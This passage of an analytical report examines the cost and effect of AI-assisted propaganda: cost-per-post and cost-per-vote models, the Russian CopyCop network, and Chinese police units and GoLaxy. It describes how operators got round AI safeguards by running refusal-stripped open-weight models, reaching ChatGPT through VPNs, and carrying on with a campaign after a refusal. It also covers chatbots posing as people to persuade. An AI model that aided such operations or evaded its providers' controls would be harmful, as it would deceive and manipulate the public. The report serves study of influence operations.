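A state can spread these costs over more posts. In the original example, fine-tuning saves $735,000 over ten million posts, so Musser's advice against custom models doesn't extend to fine-tuning. Still, most of the saving comes from using any model instead of human writers. Writing ten million posts by hand would cost $4.4 million. An ordinary model reduces this to $1.96 million, and fine-tuning reduces it to $1.23 million. Spread over three years, the saving from fine-tuning is about $245,000 a year, compared with the Internet Research Agency's estimated budget of $10 million in 2014.

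Musser similarly compared a $600 fine-tuned model with an equally good hosted one whose provider bans propagandists. The fine-tuned model needed at least 130,000 posts to pay off, because its only advantage was avoiding the bans.

### What the post model leaves out

The formula assumes that somebody checks every draft. Musser accepts that an operator who only wants to distract people could skip this, since the quality of each post would hardly matter. In the example above, posting an ordinary model's drafts unchecked would cut the cost from 19.6 cents to one cent, more than twice the saving from training. A training run could be worth much more than the table indicates if it made the model reliable enough to post without supervision. But an ordinary model that was already reliable enough would save the same money with no training.

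The share of usable drafts also depends partly on the worker. Someone who spends longer repairing drafts can use more of them, which raises *p* and lowers *α*. Editing can therefore achieve some of what training does, but it takes more of the worker's time.

Musser's model counts only cost, so it probably understates the appeal of language models to operators who write badly in the target language. Clumsy idioms and copied text have often exposed foreign operations, and a language model that avoids them might keep an account active for longer.

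Organisations may also ignore a saving. Musser suggests that a propaganda office whose status depends on its headcount has little reason to cut staff. Operators were also slow to adopt fake images and video until the tools became easy to use. The same preference for easy tools would favour an ordinary chatbot over a fine-tuned model, even where the fine-tuned model is cheaper.

The biggest omission is distribution, which Musser leaves out deliberately, noting that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than writing for it. If writing is a fifth of an operation's budget, the training run in the example, which cuts the cost of writing by 37%, reduces the whole budget by about 7%.

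### What a campaign pays for a vote

Chen and colleagues at Yale started from the problem of distribution, since a person has to receive a message before accepting it. Most experiments on AI persuasion pay people to receive the message, so they measure only acceptance.

The researchers first measured acceptance, recruiting 5,198 people through Prolific in December 2024. Some chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Others watched a three-minute video in which a teacher argued for the same policy, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher each raised support for the policy by about 16 percentage points. Five weeks later, each effect was about 7 points.

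For half of the people in the chatbot group, the model posed as Nicole, a teacher in El Paso. This made no measurable difference to its persuasiveness. The UK experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues had left open whether a model is more persuasive when it pretends to be a person, and this result suggests that it isn't, at least in a single short chat.

A second experiment with 5,267 people compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbot was slightly more persuasive on immigration and the minimum wage. On letting transgender people use the restroom of their choice, the advertisement raised support by 9.8 points and the chatbot by 6.0. Averaged over the three issues, the two were equally persuasive.

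Chen and colleagues then estimated the cost of persuading one more person:

$$\text{cost per vote} = \frac{R + I}{e}$$

Here *R* is the cost of recruiting someone into a conversation, *I* is its inference cost (about $0.05), and *e* is its lasting effect. With *e* set at 5 percentage points, 20 conversations produce one "vote".

To measure *R*, they bought ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot about immigration. The first campaign cost $199.74, reached 14,523 accounts and produced 650 clicks, but only 55 people typed anything to the chatbot. The second, which offered $1 for a conversation, reached 8,253 people, of whom 102 typed at least one message and 73 typed at least two. They also calculated what the same conversation would cost on Prolific.

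| Recruitment | Cost per conversation | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

In the unpaid campaign, recruitment made up almost 99% of the cost of a conversation. Free inference would lower the cost per vote by only $1.

Paying people helped less than the table suggests. Of the 248 people in the paid trial, 59% sent no messages to the chatbot. The team budgeted for 168 gift cards, so at least 66 of the people who claimed one had sent no messages. If a conversation counts only when the user sends at least two messages, the paid campaign costs $73 per vote, about the same as the unpaid one.

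### The $100 comparison

Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading a voter with video advertisements costs $100, which makes the chatbot look cheaper, but the result depends heavily on two choices.

People watch an advertisement much less attentively on YouTube than in a paid survey, so its effect there must be smaller than the effect measured in the survey. The team asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect would survive. The median answer was 14%, but the team used the lowest, 1%, because real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. The team also used a price of $50 per thousand views, a figure from campaign professionals, although Google's data suggested $2.70 to $8.10.

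An effect of 5 points reduced to 1% is 0.05 points, and a view costs 5 cents, so the cost per vote is $0.05 / 0.0005 = $100. Other choices give very different answers:

| Share of the effect that survives | $50 per thousand views | $8.10 per thousand | $2.70 per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (lowest answer) | $100 | $16 | $5.40 |
| 14% (median answer) | $7 | $1.16 | $0.39 |
| 60% (highest answer) | $1.67 | $0.27 | $0.09 |

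The chatbot is cheaper only in the top left corner. With the median expert's answer and the higher advertising price, the video costs about a tenth as much per vote as a chatbot whose users are recruited through unpaid Meta advertisements.

The team did not apply this reduction to the chatbot. A smaller one would be reasonable, since someone who chooses to start a conversation is probably more attentive than someone waiting for a YouTube advertisement to end. But it found that people recruited through Meta engaged less than those on Prolific, where the team had measured the effect. If the effect were half as large, a vote would cost $147 through the unpaid Meta campaign. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and call the calculation a bounding exercise.

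The 5-point effect is approximate. The paper's main text attributes it to the tuition question, but its appendix gives 6.9 points for that question and 5.3 for the average of the three immigration questions. Using 6.9 points lowers the cost per vote from $74 to $53. The Meta trial also had only 55 conversations, so chance alone could put the cost per vote anywhere from about $57 to $97.

The experiments measured support for a policy rather than votes. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes an experiment with over 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. A pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris voters almost four points towards him on a 100-point scale, and a pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump voters about 2.3 points towards her. Few changed how they planned to vote. The political scientist Lisa Argyle explained that such a chatbot makes people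 feel warmer towards the other candidate without changing their view of their own candidate. The price of a changed vote is therefore probably well above $74.

### A more persuasive model with the same audience

The formula also shows what persuasion training is worth. Suppose it makes the chatbot 50% more persuasive, which is close to the largest gain in the UK experiments, and the recruitment cost stays the same. The lasting effect rises from 5 points to 7.5:

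| Recruitment | Ordinary chatbot | 50% more persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement | $74 | $49 |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 | $53 | $35 |
| Prolific | $48 | $32 |

The cost per vote falls by a third in each case. In general, a gain of *g* lowers it by *g*/(1 + *g*), so the average gain of 32% for the Llama models would lower it by 24%, and the 6% gain for hosted models by less than 6%. These reductions are upper limits, because the reward model in the UK experiments also made every conversation more expensive. If choosing among many replies adds 50 cents to a conversation, the cost per vote rises from $74 to $79 despite a 6% gain in persuasion. The calculation also assumes that the extra persuasion lasts, which the UK team didn't test.

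Halving the cost of recruitment would help more than the 50% gain, since it would cut the $74 to $37. A campaign might do that with a better advertisement or a mailing list of people who already trust it.

Ordinary models may have become more persuasive anyway. Three of the same researchers, Chen, Kalla and Le, attribute the newer chatbots' lead over campaign advertisements to gains in general capability. But on immigration, the chatbots' average effect was 20.3 points in both studies, and their lead grew because the video's effect fell from 19.1 points in the first to 13.5 in the second. Claude's own effect rose from 20.3 to 22.4 points on immigration and from 12.5 to 15.9 on the minimum wage. The two studies used different samples and prompts, so this comparison is loose. Gains of 10% and 27% would reduce the $74 to between $58 and $67, and the campaign would get them by switching to a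 newer model.

The saving is larger where a campaign now pays people to hold the conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested models against professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. In text conversations, the models moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters, who had researched the issues in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a separate test, a model was more than three times as effective as canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

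The debaters earned £30 an hour, so a typical 14-minute conversation cost about £7 in basic pay. Replacing that with five cents of inference saves money, and the models needed no special training to do it. But the researchers had recruited the people being persuaded, and a campaign would still have to find them. The models' advantage also disappeared when they had to write at human speed and length, which suggests that it came mainly from the amount of information they supplied. A campaign may struggle to use that advantage by text message, because few people want to read 300-word texts.

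### How many people reply

The Meta trial was a small test by a university, but American campaigns have since tried the same thing on a large scale. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a growing number of midterm candidates using chatbots to text voters, in some cases to change their minds. Dividing the reported responses by the number of people or messages gives rates close to the trial's:

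| Outreach | People or messages | Responses | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid Meta trial, 2025 | 8,253 people saw the advertisement | 73 conversations with two or more messages | 0.9% |
| Wisconsin Supreme Court election, 2026 | Over 1.1 million voters received texts | Over 10,000 responded | about 0.9% |
| Vector Political's clients, 2026 | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 conversations | 0.8% to 1.2% |

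The Wisconsin figures come from the group that sent the texts, as quoted in Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Vector Political, which sells AI texting, gave its figures to NPR for Javaid's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026). Both have an interest in reporting high rates. A response may also be only a request to stop, so the agreement between the three rates is partly a coincidence. Javaid reports that about 5 to 10% of people respond to texts, far more than the 1% or so in the table. The gap could arise if campaigns text each person several times, or if Vector doesn't count every reply as a conversation.

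None of these sources gives the price of a text. If each text cost 3 cents, the Wisconsin campaign would have spent about $3.30 per response, slightly less than the unpaid Meta advertisements cost per conversation. At the same 5-point effect, the cost would be $67 per vote.

Vector's Marty Santalucia told Javaid that 10 to 20% of those who respond exchange ten or more texts, and that some talk to the chatbot for hours. The firm's clients also learn what voters care about, a benefit that the cost per vote doesn't include. Others in the business doubt that chatbots can make political texting effective again. Jessica Alter, whose organisation helps Democrats with digital campaigning, argued that political texts worked until campaigns sent too many. If so, a cheap chatbot could raise the cost of recruitment for everyone by encouraging even more texts.

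The price also depends on how much the campaign asks of people. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a social media study, needed participants who would complete a survey and keep a browser extension installed for at least a week. Recruiting 9,386 people cost over $400,000, or about $43 each. More than 80% of the money was spent on finding people rather than paying them for surveys. The researchers tried social media advertisements but dropped them as too expensive. An operation hoping to build a long relationship between voters and a chatbot might face costs closer to $43 per person than to the $3.68 for a brief chat.

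A campaign could also avoid having to recruit people by not holding conversations. Petrova (2026) describes experiments in which talking to a chatbot persuaded people no better than reading a single basic argument. This conflicts with the immediate results of the UK experiments, though not with the results after a month. A short message needs no reply, so it can go out as an ordinary advertisement or post. But people would then pay it less attention, which is also why experts expected a video shown on YouTube to have only a fraction of its original effect.

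By the two studies' figures, the $3,700 that a training run saves an operator over 50,000 posts would buy about 1,000 conversations through Meta, or 50 votes at a 5-point effect. Neither study estimates how many people 50,000 posts would persuade.

Persuasion costs much less for a company whose chatbot people already use. The main chatbots had an estimated 121 million daily users in March 2025, whom the companies could reach without advertising. With no recruitment cost, Chen and colleagues' formula gives a cost of about $1 per vote. The company would have little reason to care about a cost that low, but a model 50% more persuasive would persuade 50% more of the people it talked to about politics. An outside operator could get the same benefit only by gaining control of a chatbot that people already use or by building one that they want to use.

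## CopyCop: a fake-news network on its own servers

CopyCop, also tracked as Storm-1516, is a Russian influence operation that publishes through hundreds of fake news websites. Its operators first used a hosted model to help fill the sites and later moved to open-weight models on their own server. Generated text made the websites much easier to fill, but the stories that reached large audiences relied on forged evidence, staged videos and influencers.

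Recorded Future, the security company that named the network, concludes in *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) that John Mark Dougan very likely runs the sites. Dougan is a former Florida sheriff's deputy who fled to Moscow in 2016. His supporters include the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank, and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

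### From copying to a hosted model

The network grew out of DCWeekly, a site that posed as a Washington news outlet. At first DCWeekly copied its stories, mostly from the partisan American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and sometimes replaced the original outlet's name with its own. On 20 September 2023 its wording became original, although the facts, quotations and pictures still matched stories published elsewhere. One article that day included a line crediting OpenAI's GPT-3.

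*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) uses this switch to measure how AI changed a real operation. It analyses 22,889 articles that DCWeekly published between April and November 2023.

| Measure | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per day, relative to the busier months before AI | 1 | 2.4 |
| Mixture of topics (entropy) | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Score for mentioning guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
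| Score for mentioning crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Score for international news | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Score for US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |

The rise in output may not be entirely due to AI. Wack and colleagues could not rule out other changes inside the operation, and a simple script could also have copied more articles. The model more clearly widened the choice of sources. It could translate Russian state media into English and add a partisan slant to mainstream reports, so DCWeekly no longer needed originals that already had the right tone.

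The entropy figure is weaker evidence of breadth than it looks. It is calculated for each article as

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the article devoted to topic $i$. An article about a single topic has an entropy of zero. The team averaged this over all the articles, so the increase shows that individual articles mixed more topics, and a site could cover many more subjects without any change in the average. The scores in the other rows, which are a model's confidence from 0 to 1, do show that the subject matter shifted. The Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023 explains some of this, but guns and crime still rose after the team adjusted for coverage of Israel and Ukraine.

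To test persuasion, the team showed Americans recruited through Prolific articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before DCWeekly switched to AI and ten from after, and analysed 880 responses. Both sets increased agreement with the articles' main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers of both sets found the website about equally credible. DCWeekly had copied the older articles from established partisan outlets, so the articles it produced with AI were about as persuasive as those outlets' work.

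Some articles contained leaked text in which a model scored a source story for importance, so the operators probably used AI to choose stories as well as to rewrite them. Judge models score text in a similar way, but nothing suggests that the operators used these scores for training.

### Which stories spread

By March 2024 the network had 12 other sites, which had published more than 19,000 articles. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) describes uploads every 60 minutes and many signs that the network used OpenAI's models. More than 90 articles on one site seem to have been published unchecked, since they still contained the operators' instructions to the model to write with a conservative slant against the French government.

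The articles that attracted attention were a much smaller group written by people. One falsely claimed that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought King Charles's former residence, and a single social media post about it received over 250,000 views in 24 hours. In May the network registered 120 more websites in three days. The network had over 1,000 author profiles (Recorded Future, 2024), but by early June its new AI-written articles had received little or no amplification on social media.

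DCWeekly's first hit, in October 2023, had also relied on a video. The story alleged that Zelenskyy's wife had spent $1.1 million at Cartier in New York, and the video showed an interview with a supposed former shop employee, who turned out to be a student and beauty salon manager from St Petersburg. Another DCWeekly story, about luxury yachts Zelenskyy had supposedly bought with American aid, spread to tens of thousands of social media users and to members of Congress. The AI-written articles around such stories helped the site look like a working newspaper, but they didn't supply the forged evidence.

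### The move to a private server

In the spring of 2024 the sites began to have trouble accessing Western AI systems. Dougan then asked the Center for Geopolitical Expertise to fund a server that could generate its own AI content, and the server started running that summer, according to an October 2024 *Washington Post* investigation reprinted by the Sun Journal. The investigation drew on more than 150 documents obtained by a European intelligence service.

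The documents show that a GRU officer with the cover name Yury Khoroshevsky paid Dougan starting in April 2022. Some of the payments came after the trouble with Western AI began. Dougan told the *Post* that he worked independently, that nobody sent him money and that the documents must be fabricated. The US Treasury has also said that the GRU financed his AI servers. None of these accounts gives the price of the server.

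A private server protected the operators from being cut off by a provider. Clint Watts, head of Microsoft's Threat Analysis Center, told the *Post* that producing more in-house also made Dougan harder to detect. The operators can't have moved mainly to save money on text generation, because hosted models were already cheap. At the prices Musser assumed for 2023, 19,000 short drafts would have cost between $11 and $460, and full articles perhaps several times as much.

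According to McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, the server led to an explosion of output. Total views of the network's content rose from 37.7 million in May 2024 to 64 million in October. These figures appear to be running totals that began in September 2023, so the server's effect on reach was probably smaller than it looks. If so, the network gained about 4.7 million views a month before May and 5.3 million a month afterwards, an increase of about 12% as a presidential election approached.

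Staged videos contributed heavily to that audience. A video falsely accusing the vice-presidential candidate Tim Walz of abusing a student received nearly 5 million views on X in less than a day. Researchers thought Dougan's network was probably behind it. If the 64 million includes those views, the video accounted for almost a fifth of the growth after May. Its supposed witness was probably AI-generated, so AI may have made the staging cheaper too, but a text model did not produce the video.

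### Trained on Russian news, or downloaded ready-made?

The 2025 report by Recorded Future gives strong evidence that the network ran its own models. The evidence about which models it ran, and whether anyone had trained them for propaganda, is much weaker:

| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The network ran models on its own server | A chatbot login page on Dougan's infrastructure, a script shown in a television interview and Dougan's own account | Strong |
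| The models were based on Llama 3 | Dougan's reference to a Llama model and a leaked message about the model's knowledge cutoff | Fairly good |
| They were one or both of two particular downloads | These were the most popular versions fitting the description | Weak |
| The operators had trained them on Russian state media | Dougan had asked for articles to use in training | No evidence that training took place |

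The leaked message, in an article from February 2025, gave the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2023. Llama's cutoff was March 2023, but the dates models give are often inexact. Recorded Future used the message and Dougan's description to narrow the candidates to two versions of Meta's 8-billion-parameter model that lacked the usual refusals. Other people had made these versions and published them for anyone to download.

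At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan complained that there were no very good models for amplifying Russian news and called for training them from a Russian perspective. He said he had asked TASS, the Russian state news agency, for access to its articles so that he could fine-tune Western models. This shows that he wanted a slanted model, but Recorded Future presents no evidence that TASS agreed or that he went on to train one. His complaint also suggests that he didn't yet have a model he was happy with.

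Even if he had succeeded, training on the TASS articles alone would have been imitation rather than preference fine-tuning. A larger model could have written preference pairs for him, as in PoliTune, so needing TASS's permission was not a serious technical obstacle.

The downloaded models sometimes left comments about the rewriting task in the finished article, or failed to produce text in the format the publishing software needed. Recorded Future suggests that removing the refusals had made the models worse at following instructions. This is plausible, but the network had also left instructions in published articles when it used OpenAI's models, so careless automation must be part of the explanation.

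### More than 300 new sites in 2025

The network created more than 300 websites between January and September 2025. They included 94 aimed at Germany's federal election, at least 141 posing as French news outlets and 35 posing as American ones. Others targeted Canada, Norway and Armenia. Sites for a fictional fact-checking organisation published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, languages the network had not used before. The operators also spread stories against Moldova's president before the country's parliamentary election.

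Most of the sites were probably reserves. Of the 35 American sites, Recorded Future found only six that had carried the network's own fabricated stories or received any mention on social media. The other 29 were republishing rewritten news. Supplying so many sites with text would have been laborious without AI or automated copying, but the number of sites is weak evidence of how many people read them.

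Recorded Future nonetheless considers CopyCop unusually effective. Its stories regularly reach Categories Three and Four on the Breakout Scale, and some have reached Category Five. The company thinks Portal Kombat, another Russian network, probably publishes more but breaks out less consistently. Influencers and other Russian networks, including Portal Kombat, help spread CopyCop's stories.

### The 2026 hack

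The operation was still active in late 2026. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) describes a campaign to undermine confidence in the Baltic countries' ability to defend themselves. YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026) reports that the network spread fabricated claims about three Democratic Senate candidates before the American midterm elections.

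In November 2026 hackers published data from Dougan's devices. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* (Hock, 2026), published by the German investigative outlet CORRECTIV, reports that the data confirms the Center for Geopolitical Expertise financed Dougan's work. In 2022 and 2023, Khoroshevsky regularly sent him proof of payment for running the websites. The leak also includes a simulation of the program Dougan developed to spread AI-assisted articles in bulk. *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* (Bernhard, 2026) calls this program the centrepiece of the campaign. CORRECTIV checked samples of the data against other records, and one person confirmed sending Dougan an email that appears in the data.

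Dougan seems to have earned very little. *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026), which drew on the same leak for the Russian outlet The Insider, describes him as broke and out of favour by 2026 after years of virtually unpaid work. The payments in the documents may therefore have gone mostly on servers and websites. His low pay also limits how much money AI could save by replacing his labour.

The cost of distribution is harder to establish. Hock reports that the campaign relies on a network of influencers, who sometimes give it significant reach. Uniting Now (2026), in *NEW LEAK REVEALS HOW AMERICAN FUGITIVE HELPED RUSSIA INTERFERE*, says they are paid and that the operation hired actors for its videos. That account is a second-hand newsletter summary that gives no amounts, so it is only weak evidence of what the network spends.

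### What preference training would have added

AI clearly lowered CopyCop's production costs. It supplied original wording, translations and a chosen slant, so a small team could fill hundreds of websites. It also helped distribution indirectly, because a site full of news is a better place to put a fake story, and a blocked site is easier to replace. The operators apparently had no training costs, since they could use models that others had already trained and published.

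A preference-trained model would probably have added little to CopyCop. The leaked notes show that ordinary prompted models already produced the slant the operators asked for. Price was unlikely to be the obstacle to training by 2025, based on the earlier cost ledger. Training could have made the models more consistent and reduced formatting errors, but a newer open-weight model or a simple check before publication might have done the same.

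Making the articles more persuasive would also have helped little. The background articles had few readers, while the successful stories made shocking claims backed by forged documents or false witnesses. Training might have improved the wording of the fabricated stories, but no one has measured how much the wording helped them spread.

Cheap text could matter more if chatbots draw on it. Dougan said in January 2025 that he wanted to influence what AI models repeat, and Recorded Future warns that large quantities of pro-Russian articles could enter search results and training data. A chatbot might treat the same story on several sites as independent confirmation. Many seemingly varied articles would then be valuable even if few people read them, and an ordinary model can produce them.

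## Chinese police units and GoLaxy: local models beside large staffs

Chinese police units run covert campaigns with hundreds of staff, whereas CopyCop needed only a small team. Some of the units seem to have tried open-weight models on their own machines. Most of the evidence about the units comes from one ChatGPT user's reports to superiors, and much of the evidence about their suppliers comes from a leak at the company GoLaxy. Neither source shows that anyone trained a model for propaganda.

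Better model training would probably save little for a unit of this size. It would shorten only the time staff spend writing, and most of their known posts on Western platforms get little response.

### "Cyber special operations"

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a now-banned ChatGPT account that belonged to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user mostly asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations", the user's term for covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad.

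According to one report, the user's province had 300 operators, and other reports mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The user described thousands of accounts, many of them fake, and activity on over 300 foreign platforms as well as Chinese ones. A monthly report claimed that teams in the province had experimented with two Chinese open-weight language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. The operations used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and paperwork as well as for writing, but OpenAI does not mention any fine-tuning.

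In one update, the user counted over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of the posts, or under 0.3%, drew more than 300 shares or comments. Someone reporting to superiors has more reason to exaggerate that number than to understate it, so the real response was probably no better. Some of the shares may also have come from the operation's own accounts.

OpenAI could match some of the user's claims to activity online, but not the ones about staff, models and reach:

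| The user's claim | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|
| 300 operators in one province | None |
| Trials of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 | None for this unit, though OpenAI had caught other Chinese users trying to use open-weight models |
| 50,000 posts, under 150 with a large response | None |
| A campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi | The same rare hashtag on several platforms, often from accounts created in late October 2025 |
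| A fake obituary for the dissident Jie Lijian | A 2023 Voice of America report on the rumour, and an X account that posted an obituary at the time |
| False complaints against the dissident Hui Bo's X account | X had restricted the account, but OpenAI couldn't confirm that the complaints were the reason |

Posting was only part of the work. The user listed over 100 tactics, including hacking livestreams, spreading rumours about dissidents and putting up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives. The user said operators once posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident about public statements. The user also claimed that some targets had lost followers or stopped posting. If so, intimidation probably achieved more than argument, and a more persuasive model would add little to it.

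### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. She had criticised the state of human rights in the Chinese region of Inner Mongolia. The proposed plan had six parts, including posting negative comments, stoking anger about US tariffs, and sending complaints to politicians from fake email accounts posing as foreign residents.

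ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The campaign still included five of the plan's six parts, so the refusal had not hindered the operators much. It isn't clear whether a person or another model finished the plan.

OpenAI found almost no audience for the campaign. Its hashtag, which means "right-wing symbiont", appeared in small quantities on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv. By late November, none of the campaign's YouTube videos had more than four views, and its most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. OpenAI probably missed some of the activity because, by the user's count, platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days.

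In November, a second version of the hashtag appeared in more idiomatic Japanese. A better model might have produced the idiomatic wording the first time, but the campaign would still have lost its accounts.

### What GoLaxy said it had built

GoLaxy is a Beijing company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research institution, and sells tools for monitoring public opinion. In 2025 two researchers at Vanderbilt University, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson, obtained 399 pages of its internal documents. According to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025), the source seems to have been an employee unhappy about wages and working conditions. The documents are better evidence of what GoLaxy hopes to do than of what it has done, though Vanderbilt's archive page, *The GoLaxy Documents*, says the company deploys AI-driven propaganda at scale.

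In a presentation script, apparently from 2020, GoLaxy's team described a "smart propaganda system" called GoPro. They said the software follows political events, picks out influential people to target, helps write content and posts it through fake accounts. Its writing tools could continue a passage, draft a long article, or reword a text in several ways. More than 50 researchers worked on the system, and they had built up several hundred humanlike accounts on Twitter, Facebook and Telegram.

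The team told its audience that raising many such accounts abroad took a lot of resources and technical work. A scheduling note from November 2020 spaces likes and follows hours apart, partly because the team had too few internet addresses. Yet a staffing plan for 2021 assigned six people to writing and delivering content and only one to raising accounts.

The presentation claimed that parts of GoPro were already in use at the Ministry of State Security, in military intelligence and at the government office for Hong Kong and Macau. Former American officials told The New York Times that US spy agencies had information confirming GoLaxy's work with Chinese intelligence. There are still good reasons to discount the sales talk:

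- The presenters were asking the Academy's leaders for support, and the project had no dedicated state funding at the time.
- They called the system a first step and admitted that it fell short of what the state needed.
- The 2021 plan set aside 2022 and 2023 for finding the system's core users, which suggests that it didn't yet have an established customer base.
- The security sales team's target for 2020 was 42 million yuan, or about $6 million, but 22 million of that was assigned to three salespeople the company had yet to hire.

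GoLaxy denies building a bot network or doing any work on Hong Kong or elections. But in its weekly report on Taiwan from 1 December 2023, six weeks before the island's presidential election, it gave advice on influencing the vote. The report analysed 634,448 posts and interactions and recommended mobilising an online "army" against the ruling party's attacks on its main rival. The New York Times could not establish whether GoPro had automatically written or distributed any propaganda.

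### Which models GoLaxy used

The scripts, plans and specifications among the documents do not name any large language model or mention fine-tuning. Most of the dated documents are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

In *The GoLaxy Revelations* (Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues, 2025), a podcast interview, Brett Goldstein said that the documents show older kinds of neural network. He and Benson had extrapolated the move to generative AI from a partnership with DeepSeek that GoLaxy advertised on its website. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* presents DeepSeek as the model that already powers the company's fake personas, but the published evidence doesn't establish that. According to *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026), a study for the German Marshall Fund, GoLaxy has publicly claimed only that DeepSeek improved its monitoring products.

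Leaked papers from 2024 offer some evidence that Geedge Networks, another company that came out of the Academy, was interested in fine-tuning. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) analyses these papers, in which the company's researchers complained of a GPU shortage and explored fine-tuning on the Nvidia chips they had. The researchers wanted to predict which citizens might cause trouble, not to persuade anyone. A chip shortage would hardly prevent preference training for a small model, which takes about ten GPU-hours, whereas analysing a population's internet traffic takes enormous computing power.

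### A crowded market for public opinion services

GoLaxy has many competitors, and no single supplier dominates the market. Ohlberg traces the monitoring industry to the Party's fear of public anger online, which can end an official's career. In 2016 a central directive made government units at every level responsible for responding quickly to such anger. Police bureaus, courts, hospitals and universities now buy monitoring services from a wide range of companies, many of them local and many with ties to state media.

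Some suppliers also sell "smart" systems for posting comments, but these are mostly for managing people. One from Beijing Wisdom Star mainly monitors staff, simplifies their tasks and evaluates their performance. In domestic campaigns, government employees do some of the commenting, and the Communist Youth League has organised 20 million part-time volunteers. Their labour can be very cheap, so automating their writing would save little money.

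Foreign campaigns are harder to staff because few skilled operators write foreign languages well. Ohlberg expects generative AI to help most with this. Companies are already building DeepSeek's R1 into their products or basing their own models on it, but she doesn't report that anyone has trained these models to persuade. Fully autonomous systems still seem to be mostly in testing, and the fake accounts in GoLaxy's files were in early development. GoLaxy also had trouble creating personas on Facebook and was short of money.

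Ohlberg draws on procurement records but gives no contract prices, and military and intelligence buyers rarely disclose theirs. The closest available figures are GoLaxy's $6 million sales target and a valuation of $44.2 million in August 2022, which The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025) takes from the data company PitchBook. They suggest a modest business but don't show what a city police bureau pays for a network of fake accounts.

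### Why some operators still used ChatGPT

Some of these operators still use an American service that bars users in China, which suggests that local models don't meet all their needs. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, banned by June 2026, whose users had reached the service through VPNs, which hide a user's location.

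The first group ran the campaign against American data centres, posing as Americans worried about electricity bills. Its members probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. The second group criticised US tariffs and technology policy in English, Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan. One of its users called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated commenters, and the group's prompts often used the language of public security work. Its campaign, like the first group's, got little response, and OpenAI rated it Category One on the Breakout Scale.

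OpenAI says it cannot determine why the operators chose an American model. One possible reason is that ChatGPT could do many jobs in one place. Both groups wanted images as well as text, and DeepSeek-R1 can't produce images. The first group also used ChatGPT to write code for automating logins, tidy lists of usernames and edit work reports. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reports that Chinese operators had used it for office work before, including performance reviews for their bosses.

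Another explanation is that the market is fragmented. A police unit may have its own server and a policy of using Chinese models, while a contractor's employee uses whatever is convenient. Even the user who reported on the local models used ChatGPT to polish the reports, which is how OpenAI found out about the operation.

These cases show that some operators accepted the risk of a ban to use an ordinary chatbot. This is weak evidence that they cared more about convenience and general ability than about having a model trained for propaganda. The cases can't show how common local models are, because OpenAI sees only its own users.

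### What a better model would save

None of these sources gives the operators' pay. If each operator costs $12,000 a year, including overheads, the 300 in the user's province would cost $3.6 million annually.

In the earlier example based on Musser's formula, an ordinary model cut the cost of writing a post by 55%, and fine-tuning saved another 17% of the original cost. The table applies those percentages to the staff bill for three possible shares of time spent on writing, because the actual share is unknown.

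| Share of staff time spent writing | Yearly cost of writing by hand | Saved by an ordinary model | Further saving from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $180,000 | $100,000 | $30,000 (2 or 3 operators) |
| 20% | $720,000 | $400,000 | $120,000 (10 operators) |
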